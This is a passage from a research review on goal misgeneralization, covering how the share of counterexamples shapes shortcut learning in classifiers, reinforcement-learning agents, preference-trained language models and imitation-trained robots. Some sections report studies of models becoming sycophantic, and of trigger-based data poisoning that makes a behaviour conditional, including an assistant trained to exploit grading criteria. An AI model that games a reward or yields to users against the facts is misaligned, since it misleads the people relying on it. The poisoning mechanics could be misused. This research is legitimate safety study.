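One likely reason Cheese on a Dish needs fewer distinguishing levels is that the cheese moves from level to level even when it is on the dish. The mouse therefore learns from every level how to reach objects in different places, and needs the distinguishing levels only to learn which object to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is always in the same place except in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse has to learn from those rare levels both to pursue the cheese and to find its way to other parts of the maze.

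This also makes the failures in Cheese in the Corner harder to interpret. A mouse that reliably reaches the corner may still lack the skill to reach cheese elsewhere. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent can achieve the intended goal in the new setting, for instance after a little extra training. By that definition, some of the mouse's failures might be due to a lack of capability instead.

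Keys and Chests probably needs a larger share of disambiguating levels than the cheese task because pursuing the proxy reduces the return less. A mouse that collects too many keys usually still opens the chests, only later. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 50 steps lowers a chest's value by about 5%. If delay were the only effect, pursuing the proxy in 10% of levels would reduce the average return by only 0.5%, while missing the cheese in 1% of levels would reduce it by 1%. The loss in Keys and Chests would be larger if the mouse ran out of time, since episodes end after 128 steps.

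But the penalty can't explain all the differences. *Cheese in the Corner* at α = 1% and CoinRun at 2% have similar penalties but very different outcomes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also varies α, in a simplified version of the cheese game with no inner walls. We can use this version to estimate the penalty at 1%. Mouse and cheese start in random cells of an 11 by 11 grid. A shortest path to the corner takes 10 steps on average, so it crosses 10 of the 120 cells where the cheese could be. A mouse that ignores the cheese finds it by accident one time in 12, so pursuing the proxy loses about 1% × 11/12 = 0.9% of the return. The estimate for CoinRun at 2% was also 0.9%, but there the agents mostly learned to collect the coin.

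How rare disambiguating episodes can be also depends on how the agent perceives its surroundings. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the proxy more attractive. With one copy of each, agents were fairly robust even at small values of α, and adding copies of the dish's position made them much more likely to pursue the dish. The 1% in the table is therefore a result of this design, not a general property of tasks with two objects. The effect of the extra copies resembles Lovering and colleagues' finding that language models need fewer counterexamples when the core feature is relatively easy to extract.

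More training lowered the required share slightly. At α = 0.1%, agents in Cheese on a Dish gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At still smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement. The lower required share agrees with the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε, but these results come from only three runs.

### Comparison with the classifier curves

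As with classifiers, a small share of exceptions can have a large effect on agents or almost none. Cheese in the Corner is most like Colored MNIST, where a minority fraction of 0.5% left worst-group accuracy at zero. However, the Cheese in the Corner agents generalized correctly at about 10%, while worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST was still only 66% at that share. CoinRun is more like Dominoes, where most of the improvement came between zero and the lowest share tested.

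The results are less comparable when training includes no counterexamples. Pretrained networks on Waterbirds still reached a worst-group accuracy of 38%. The CoinRun agent, trained without randomly placed coins, collected more than half of the moved coins, but nearly all of these successes were probably accidental. To compare the two curves, we would first have to measure each agent's rate of accidental successes and subtract it from its score.

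The grid-world curves may also look more abrupt than they are, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot α on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an agent's return rose in proportion to α and reached its maximum when α was 10%. The return would be 1% of its maximum when α was 0.1%, and 10% of its maximum when α was 1%. On a logarithmic scale, this steady rise would look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump.

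Gaps in the data prevent a closer comparison. The grid-world experiments tested no shares between 10% and 100%, the range in which the classifier curves tend to flatten, and the CoinRun experiments tested none between zero and 2%, where the curve must be steepest. Cheese in the Corner had eight runs, but the number for the CoinRun series is not stated. Testing CoinRun with shares such as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% would show whether its agents need fewer exceptions than the grid-world agents do.

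## Does the share of counterexamples work the same way when language models are trained on rewards?

Game-playing agents differ from classifiers in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences between their curves come from training on rewards. Language models allow a closer comparison because researchers can train similar models on nearly the same task with either labels or rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues did this in 2023, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, by adapting the experiments of Lovering and colleagues. The models trained on rewards also needed more counterexamples when the core feature was hard to detect, but a model could earn high reward on the counterexamples without having learned the core feature.

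### GPT-2 with a reward instead of labels

The researchers started with a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had already had some training on film reviews. Each prompt was a short prefix followed by the beginning of a review, which the model then continued. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the text. The reward was high for positive text if the prompt contained the core feature, and for negative text if it did not. The researchers trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely in small steps.

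In one task, the core feature was the word "film" and the spurious feature was the word "A". The share of counterexamples, *p*, is the same as the minority fraction.

| Prefix | Rewarded text | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---:|
| "A film review:" | Positive | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| "Movie review:" | Negative | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| "A movie review:" | Negative | *p* |
| "Film review:" | Positive | 0 |

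As in the supervised experiments, the next table measures relative extractability by the ratio of the two features' minimum description lengths (MDL). A low ratio means the core feature is comparatively hard to detect. The last column gives the share of counterexamples the model needed in training to earn high reward on new prompts that contain only the spurious feature.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | MDL ratio | Share needed |
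|---|---|---:|---:|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| The word "film" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Three easier features | Various | 1.33 to 5.64 | None |

With 24,576 training prompts, 1% is about 250 counterexamples. The order of the tasks fits the supervised results, but the ratio predicts the exact share poorly. The rating and film tasks have almost the same ratio, given an uncertainty of 0.05 in each, yet one needed five times as many counterexamples. Results were similar with a larger version of GPT-2 and with toxicity in place of sentiment.

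### What the model learned from the counterexamples

High reward on "A movie review:" shows only that "A" alone no longer makes the model write positive text. The prefix "Film review:" never occurred in training, so a model that wrote positive text only when the prefix contained both "A" and "film" would earn full reward on every training prompt, whatever the value of *p*. A similar rule would make errors on the Waterbirds training set, which includes both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

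Results on prompts with only the core feature were mixed, as we would expect if some models had learned the narrower rule. Reward on these prompts rose with *p* in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that in those tasks the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt.

The 50% figure for the hardest task is also doubtful because the model may have reached the threshold without learning to count spaces. Every counterexample called for negative text, so raising *p* made positive text less useful. At *p* = 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts called for positive text. In this task, the model's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when *p* was high, apparently because it wrote negative text regardless of the prompt. That policy also earns high reward on counterexamples.

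The researchers discarded runs that earned low reward on prompts with neither feature, since training had evidently failed. A model that always writes negative text would pass this check, so the published curves can still include runs that failed in this way.

Another experiment trained a small transformer with 15 million parameters to read ten digits and write five. The reward favoured rising sequences if the core feature was present and falling ones if it was absent. The spurious feature was again the digit 2. When the core feature was the digit 1, which is equally easy to detect, average reward exceeded 0.9 with 10% counterexamples. The supervised network needed only 0.1% to eliminate its errors on the corresponding task.

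This does not mean that rewards require a hundred times as many counterexamples, because writing an ordered sequence is harder than answering yes or no, and the supervised experiment used a different network. But the reward-trained models did worse on prompts with only the core feature when that feature was hard to detect, even though neither experiment included such prompts in training. Their results also varied more. Training on rewards seems to preserve the general relation between extractability and evidence but make the outcome less reliable.

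### Contrary pairs in preference data

Developers often train chat models on preferences. For each prompt, a person or another model chooses between two responses. A reward model then learns to give chosen responses higher scores, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In both methods, learning from these pairs is close to classification, because the model has to tell the chosen response from the rejected one.

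Length, style and agreement with the user can all act as spurious features. The counterexamples are pairs of responses that go against the correlation, such as a pair in which the shorter response is better. In preference datasets, the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify even a slight imbalance.

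Recent reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37 for three 8-billion-parameter models on RewardBench2, a test set for reward models. These correlations don't isolate the effect of length, since a longer response may also be more complete.

Adding contrary pairs can cause errors when the feature is sometimes relevant. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that balancing the data by length weakened the correlation between length and reward but also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Like length, word overlap is sometimes relevant, so a good text classifier should not ignore it altogether.

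Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why collecting more preferences of the same kind does not remove a shortcut. In their simplified version of DPO, the model assigns a weight to each feature and minimizes

−log σ(β θ · Δφ),

where σ is the logistic function, Δφ is the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response, θ contains the weights relative to the starting model, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. They show that the spurious features generally keep some weight even with unlimited data, either because they favour the chosen response on average or because they vary together with the core features.

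We can work out how the weight depends on the share of contrary pairs in a simple case. Suppose that one core and one spurious feature each favour one of the two responses by one unit. The core feature favours the chosen response in 90% of pairs, the spurious feature does so in a share 1 − *m*, and their errors are independent. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when

βθ_core = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and βθ_spu = ln[(1 − *m*)/*m*].

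| Share of contrary pairs | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 5% | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0 |

When the two features disagree, the model prefers the response favoured by the feature with the larger weight. As in the earlier example of a linear classifier that memorizes exceptions, the model follows the spurious feature when the share of counterexamples is below the core feature's error rate of 10%, however large the dataset. If the core feature had no errors, its weight would grow without limit and the model would follow it at any share above zero. Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so the case with errors is probably more realistic.

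### Ties as weaker counterexamples

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. They choose at random which response in each tie to label as chosen, so the spurious feature favours the rejected response in half of the ties. If the spurious feature favours the rejected response in 5% of the original pairs, and ties make up a fifth of the new mixture, that share rises to 14%. Ties carry no information about the core feature, so adding them mainly reduces the weight on the spurious feature.

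One experiment tested this with a language model that recommends hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with quality in training.

| Training | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

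Adding ties greatly improved accuracy when the correlation changed and did not reduce accuracy on the original kind of data. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, reliance on the spurious features fell steadily as the share of ties rose. Adding more ordinary pairs did not raise accuracy above a low plateau when the correlation was reversed, as the theory predicts.

The choice of ties matters as well as their number. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model without ties, then selected the ties for which this model's implicit rewards for the two responses differed most. A tie has no effect when the two rewards are equal, because its gradient is proportional to tanh(*M*/2), where *M* is the difference between them. They compared 500 selected ties with 500 random ones on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a reversed correlation at test time.

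| Task | Random ties | Selected ties |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe response, with emojis as the spurious feature | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones, so two datasets with the same share of ties can have quite different effects. Similarly, BERT learned far more about word order from some edited sentences than from others.

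Training on ties still requires someone to judge that two responses are equally good. In a discussion of the post *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a commenter considered the case where evaluators can observe only whether a response looks good after careful inspection, not whether it is good. According to the reply, ties cannot take a model beyond this standard, but they can make it rely less on what looks good at first glance.

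A training method that supplies no evidence against a shortcut may have little effect on it either way. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated samples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that it reduced reliance on a spurious feature in only half of 173 runs, which is what chance would produce.

### Agreement with the user

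Contrary pairs can teach a new shortcut if they all reward the same behavior. To stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, a developer might reward it for correcting them. But if the user is wrong in every pair, the model could learn to disagree even when the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by using 1,000 training pairs, half with wrong opinions and half with right ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises a similar concern, that training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at changing its mind for good reasons. Its combined training set for Llama-3.1 has 336 pairs aimed at resisting pressure and 875 aimed at rational updating.

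Sometimes the share of contrary pairs is hard even to define. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, which has public training data. They asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after.

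Nothing obvious in the preference data explained this. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in to a false one. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. If we counted only these visible cases, contrary pairs would make up 89% of the relevant data, and we would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

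The effect came largely from which models had written the responses. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in to users 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair reduced that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

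Swapping all the labels tests only the two extremes, so it doesn't show how the effect changes between them. The other half of the data gives a rough idea. In that half, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset. This may be because authorship predicted preference less consistently, but the prompts and responses also differed.

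Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, but filtering out as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce it. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to make a model as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset. The signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly across many pairs, whereas in Waterbirds anyone can pick out the 240 counterexamples by looking at the backgrounds.

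### When contrary data make a behaviour conditional

In most of the supervised experiments, more counterexamples meant less reliance on the shortcut. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where adding correct examples made an unwanted behaviour stronger, because the extra data taught the model when to show it.

In their simplest case, they took a network that could already recognize MNIST digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. For new images without the patch, the figure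 was at most 0.3%. These are averages over 20 runs.

Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the figure to 6.2%, so extra data alone cannot explain the increase. The original data fit two rules, "digits from 0 to 4 are 7s" and "anything with the patch is a 7". The clean images of 0 to 4 are counterexamples to the first rule but not to the second, so they pushed the network toward relying on the patch.

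Counterexamples work the same way on Waterbirds. They count against the background, and the network shifts toward a feature that still fits. That feature is the bird, which is what the designers want. On this view, the MNIST result doesn't contradict the earlier findings, but it shows that counterexamples help only if the intended feature is the one that still fits. The same problem may have occurred in GPT-2 with "A movie review:", which ruled out the spurious word by itself but not the combination of both words.

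Clarke and colleagues model the effect with a regression on two features, one for the task and one for the trigger, such as the white patch. If *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples, which carry the trigger and are meant to instil the behaviour, and *n*_c is the number of clean ones, the strength of the conditional behaviour is

*L* = 1/[1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)].

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, while *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists changing the weights of the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, perfect resemblance and 30,000 examples in total, the formula gives these results:

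| Share of poisoned examples | Strength *L* |
|---|---:|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

As the share of poisoned examples grows, the unwanted habit becomes more common and then less common, whereas the usual dose-response curves for classifiers mostly go in one direction. The share of poisoned examples is therefore a different quantity from the minority fraction. Replacing some poisoned examples with clean ones provides evidence against one rule and for another at the same time. An experiment with Qwen3-8B showed this rise and fall in the habit of answering in German when the prompt contained a particular name. The habit appeared in 58.7% of responses when 30% of the training examples were poisoned, and in no responses when all or none of the examples were poisoned.

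A weaker version of the effect also occurred with a more worrying behaviour. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked an assistant to exploit the grading criteria of a task, and the assistant did so. Such prompts are meant to keep the behaviour from spreading to other situations. The clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful advice.

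| Training data | Special prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% | – |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the special prompt. Each condition had three runs. The figures come from the point in training where each run's rate under that prompt was highest, so they probably overstate the usual rate. A test with only the ordinary prompt would still have missed the change.

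The clean data had the strongest effect when they closely matched the poisoned examples. When general instructions replaced the matching tasks, the rate under the special prompt was 9.7%. With mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than without clean data. Matched pairs also worked best for teaching BERT about word order, so the close matching that makes counterexamples effective against a shortcut can also help a model learn an unwanted condition.

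These models imitated fixed answers or predicted labels, so the results do not show how often training on rewards would produce the same effect. The effect is possible whenever a reward discourages a behaviour only in situations that the model can recognize, because contrary episodes could teach the model to avoid the behaviour in those situations and keep it elsewhere.

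## How does a rare episode in reinforcement learning differ from a rare labelled example?

An agent may learn less from a rare episode than a classifier learns from a rare labelled example, though in a few respects it may learn more. The table lists seven differences and their likely effect on the share of distinguishing levels an agent needs in training. None of the experiments described so far varied these factors one at a time, so much of the evidence is indirect.

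| Difference from labelled examples | Likely effect on the share needed |
|---|---|
| A reward only scores what the agent did | Raises it, mainly once the agent prefers the proxy |
| Returns are bounded, and a proxy can succeed by accident | Raises it |
| The agent's behaviour determines what it experiences | Usually raises it |
| Levels can be new every time | Lowers it, probably only slightly |
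| One episode contains many decisions | Probably raises it |
| Two parts of the agent can learn different proxies | Unknown |
| A low return can reflect a lack of skill | Raises the measured share |

### A reward does not name the right answer

When a classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the label gives the right answer. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward but isn't shown what it should have done, so it has to try the better behaviour before training can reinforce it.

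A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a distinguishing level the agent pursues the intended goal with probability *q* and the proxy with probability 1 − *q*. A single number *s*, the logit, controls this choice through *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), so d*q*/d*s* = *q*(1 − *q*). If a label named the intended goal as the right choice, training would minimize the cross-entropy loss −ln *q*. The push on the logit would be

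d(ln *q*)/d*s* = *q*(1 − *q*)/*q* = 1 − *q*.

If the intended goal instead earns a reward of 1 and the proxy earns 0, the expected return is *q*, and the push is only

d*q*/d*s* = *q*(1 − *q*).

| Probability of pursuing the goal, *q* | Push from a label | Push from the expected return |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

A label changes the model most when the model is most wrong, which is when a reward has almost no effect. If training follows each gradient in equally small steps, raising *q* from 1% to 50% takes about 19 times as long with a reward as with a label. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 128 times as long. But an agent that is still undecided learns from a reward half as fast as from a label, so the difference matters most if the agent learns the proxy before it has learned anything from the distinguishing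 levels.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for any task with a reward of 0 or 1 and tests it on image classification. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, either with labels or with a reward for guessing the right class. The network improved steadily with labels but hardly at all with the reward, even with many guesses per image, because it was so rarely right at the start. These tasks had no proxy goal, so the results support the calculation but do not show how many distinguishing levels an agent needs.

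Many training methods subtract a baseline, usually a prediction of the return, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Some, such as GRPO, which is widely used for language models, also divide rewards by their standard deviation over several attempts at the same input. The push then becomes √(*q*(1 − *q*)), or about 0.1 at *q* = 1%. That is ten times as strong as before but still a tenth of the push from a label. Normalizing over a batch of different levels would strengthen the signals from common and rare levels alike.

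Many methods also give the agent a small bonus for varied behaviour, which Langosco and colleagues weighted at 0.01. If this bonus applied directly to the choice between goals, it would add only about 5% to the push at *q* = 1%. But it applies to single actions, and a few random steps seldom add up to pursuing a different goal.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that averages over successful attempts only, which comes closer to training on labels as the number of attempts grows. On a million different mazes, the method did better with 4 attempts per maze than a standard reward-based method did with 128. But it still needs at least one success. At *q* = 1%, 16 attempts all fail 85% of the time, and the agent then learns nothing from that level.

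### A counterexample may cost the agent little

A classifier's loss on a counterexample has no upper limit. If the classifier relies wholly on the shortcut, it does best by trusting it with probability 1 − *m*, which gives an average loss of

−(1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*) − *m* ln *m*.

At *m* = 1% this is 0.056, or 5.6 per counterexample. At 0.1% it is 7.9 per counterexample. The loss per counterexample rises as counterexamples become rarer, which partly makes up for their small number. An agent with returns between 0 and 1 can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, however rare such levels are, and less if it often reaches the goal by accident, as in CoinRun. The two losses have different units, so we can compare only how they change with rarity.

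The agent may also learn from accidental successes. If it hits a misplaced coin while running to the right, it gets a reward, which is the experience it needs to learn that coins matter. This could be one reason why placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had such a large effect, but nobody has tested it.

The designers can also make the agent lose more reward when it follows the proxy. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and loses points for visiting a wrong one. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Such large losses could have been a strong training signal, but the agent never had a misleading partner in training.

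### The agent's behaviour determines what it experiences

A classifier trains on its counterexamples regardless of what it has learned so far, but an agent can play a distinguishing level without reaching the part where the goal and proxy differ. The share of distinguishing levels is therefore only a rough guide to the share of distinguishing experiences, and the share of experiences can change during training.

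Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create a spurious correlation by becoming good at its task. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once it has learned to take an upper path after one signal and a lower path after the other, its position reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Early in training, when it moved more randomly, the agent could reach the same position after either signal, so there were plenty of counterexamples to this correlation. They disappeared as the agent settled on its two paths, although the maze had not changed.

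To test for this, the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. They compared two training methods over ten runs each. PPO, which learns only from the agent's recent behaviour, first improved on the icy maze and then got worse as the agent committed to its usual paths. DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, continued to do well on the icy maze when it stored 100,000 steps, but got worse when it stored only 10,000. The agents in CoinRun and the grid worlds trained with PPO, so they may also have been prone to this problem.

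More random behaviour helped in some cases. DQN handled the ice even with the small store if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO did so when random actions replaced 20% of its own. But these random actions were not enough in another game, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that most other work on spurious correlations covers cases where the agent does not help create them.

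In a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. The agent's success at destroying the monsters determined when it encountered situations where shields were useless and only apples mattered. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on episodes of that length learned to value shields highly. In longer test episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes often experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

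Sometimes pursuing the proxy produces the missing counterexamples. In another of their games, an agent earned points for cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It became good enough to cut down nearly all of them, and its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. The agent corrected its behaviour without a designer raising the share of counterexamples, but only after it had done the damage. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

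When an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, researchers can choose which records it trains on more often. Gupta, Rudner and McAllister (2023) found in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that selecting informative records reduced reliance on spurious correlations with less training than selecting records at random.

### New levels cannot be memorized

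A network can memorize the few counterexamples in Waterbirds, but a game can keep generating new levels. If a fixed 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, ten times as much training gives the agent ten times as many of them. The agent cannot reduce its losses by memorizing levels it will never play again, so the training signal against the proxy should last longer, and a smaller share of these levels should be enough to teach the intended goal.

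The benefit appears to be small, since the agents trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues still pursued the proxy after thousands of new distinguishing levels. This may be because an agent that hardly ever tries the intended goal is rarely rewarded for it, so it learns little from each new level.

Some game experiments reuse levels during training. Langosco and colleagues usually trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level, so the agents could have memorized some levels. Shah and colleagues had almost 100 million CoinRun levels available for training. Goal misgeneralization occurred in both studies, so repeating levels was probably not the main cause.

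### One episode contains many decisions

A classifier makes one decision per example, and the label applies to that decision. An agent may take a hundred steps before it gets a reward, so the training algorithm has to solve the credit assignment problem of determining which steps mattered. For the mouse in a maze, only one turn may separate the route to the cheese from the route to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999 and a second factor, λ, of 0.95, which limits how far back an unexpected reward affects earlier actions. The direct signal weakens quickly with these settings, because each step back multiplies it by 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.949. This leaves 35% after 20 steps, 7% after 50 and 0.5% after 100. For longer delays, the agent depends on its own predictions of future reward, which may be wrong in exactly the rare levels.

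Delays can also favour a proxy that the agent achieves more often than the goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent learned to collect keys, although only opening chests earned a reward. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it.

These arguments suggest that agents need a larger share of distinguishing levels when episodes are long. But one distinguishing episode can also provide many useful training steps. An experiment could separate the two effects by moving the cheese further from the start without changing the share of distinguishing levels.

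### Actor and critic can learn different proxies

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. It makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic predicted. A classifier trained on labels has no critic, so it has no second part that could learn a different shortcut.

Langosco and colleagues examined both parts of the CoinRun agent that had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. In further tests, the wall behind the coin's usual position strongly affected the predictions.

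The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the actor shared the critic's learned proxy, which was to value the wall. If it had, it should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right instead.

The difference between the actor and the critic is less surprising given what each had to learn. Training episodes ended when the agent touched the coin, so the actor never had to stop at the wall, and the critic never had to predict what lay beyond it. The rules they learned both fitted the training levels perfectly.

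The experiment used no distinguishing levels, so it doesn't show whether having both an actor and a critic changes the share of such levels needed. A few levels with moved coins might correct the critic first, which would then help correct the actor. But a critic that had learned the wrong proxy might slow the actor's correction. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to predict the true reward.

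### A low score can have two causes

An agent may get little reward in a distinguishing level because it pursues the proxy or because it lacks the skill to reach the goal. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in the game with the coloured spheres. The agent got stuck near one edge of the map when they turned its view upside down, and it moved skilfully to the wrong spheres when they gave it a misleading partner. A low score can show that an agent failed, but someone has to watch the agent to tell which failure occurred.

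Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and a 7% probability for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. Their definition also requires a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never say formally how low.

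Worst-group accuracy does not separate the two causes either, but the problem is greater for agents when the rare levels require skills that agents can't learn from the common ones, as is probably the case in Cheese in the Corner. An agent then needs a larger share of rare levels to reach a high return than to give up the proxy.

Experiments with robots support this distinction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) measured both how often a robot succeeded at a task and how strongly it tended to perform the wrong task because of a misleading cue. As the training data became more varied, the policies first stopped relying on the shortcut and only later learned to succeed. Measuring success alone would have made the shortcut seem to last longer than it did.

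### Shortcuts in policies trained without rewards

These robots learned by imitation rather than from rewards. They were trained to predict the action an expert took in each situation. Every step therefore has a label, so small rewards and delayed credit cannot explain their shortcuts.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from a human driver. If the camera can see a brake light on the dashboard, the policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, but it is an effect of braking. If the expert brakes for 50 camera frames at a time and the light is off only in the first, counterexamples make up 2% of the braking frames. A policy that gets only those frames wrong would look accurate on recorded drives and would never start to brake on the road. A small share of errors can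 therefore be much more serious for a policy than for a classifier, because each action affects what comes next.

The researchers tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks and games. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to do well, or failed completely. In Pong, the extra input lowered the error on new demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. The researchers also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy that knew the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better but drove about half as far as one that did not.

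Their remedy is to train a network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the subset that gives the best policy, either by trying the policies or by asking an expert what to do when the policies choose different actions. This took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations that arise as the policy runs.

The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of it has so far needed its own remedy or burdensome queries to an expert. It also describes a case in which a policy can match part of its target exactly by copying its input, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some attribute these failures to feedback from the policy's own actions rather than to causal confusion.

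Robots trained to follow spoken or written instructions can learn to ignore them. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained policy π₀ on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they asked the robot to do the second task from the first viewpoint, it often did the first task instead. They then tried two remedies. The shortcut score in the table runs from 0 (no reliance on the viewpoint) to 1.

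| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with new combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third task, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task helped even though the new data never showed either original task from its missing viewpoint. The third task was still a counterexample to the rule that the viewpoint determines the task. Much as GPT-2 may have learned a rule that combined two words, the policy could have followed the instruction for the third task and the viewpoint for the other two, but it did not.

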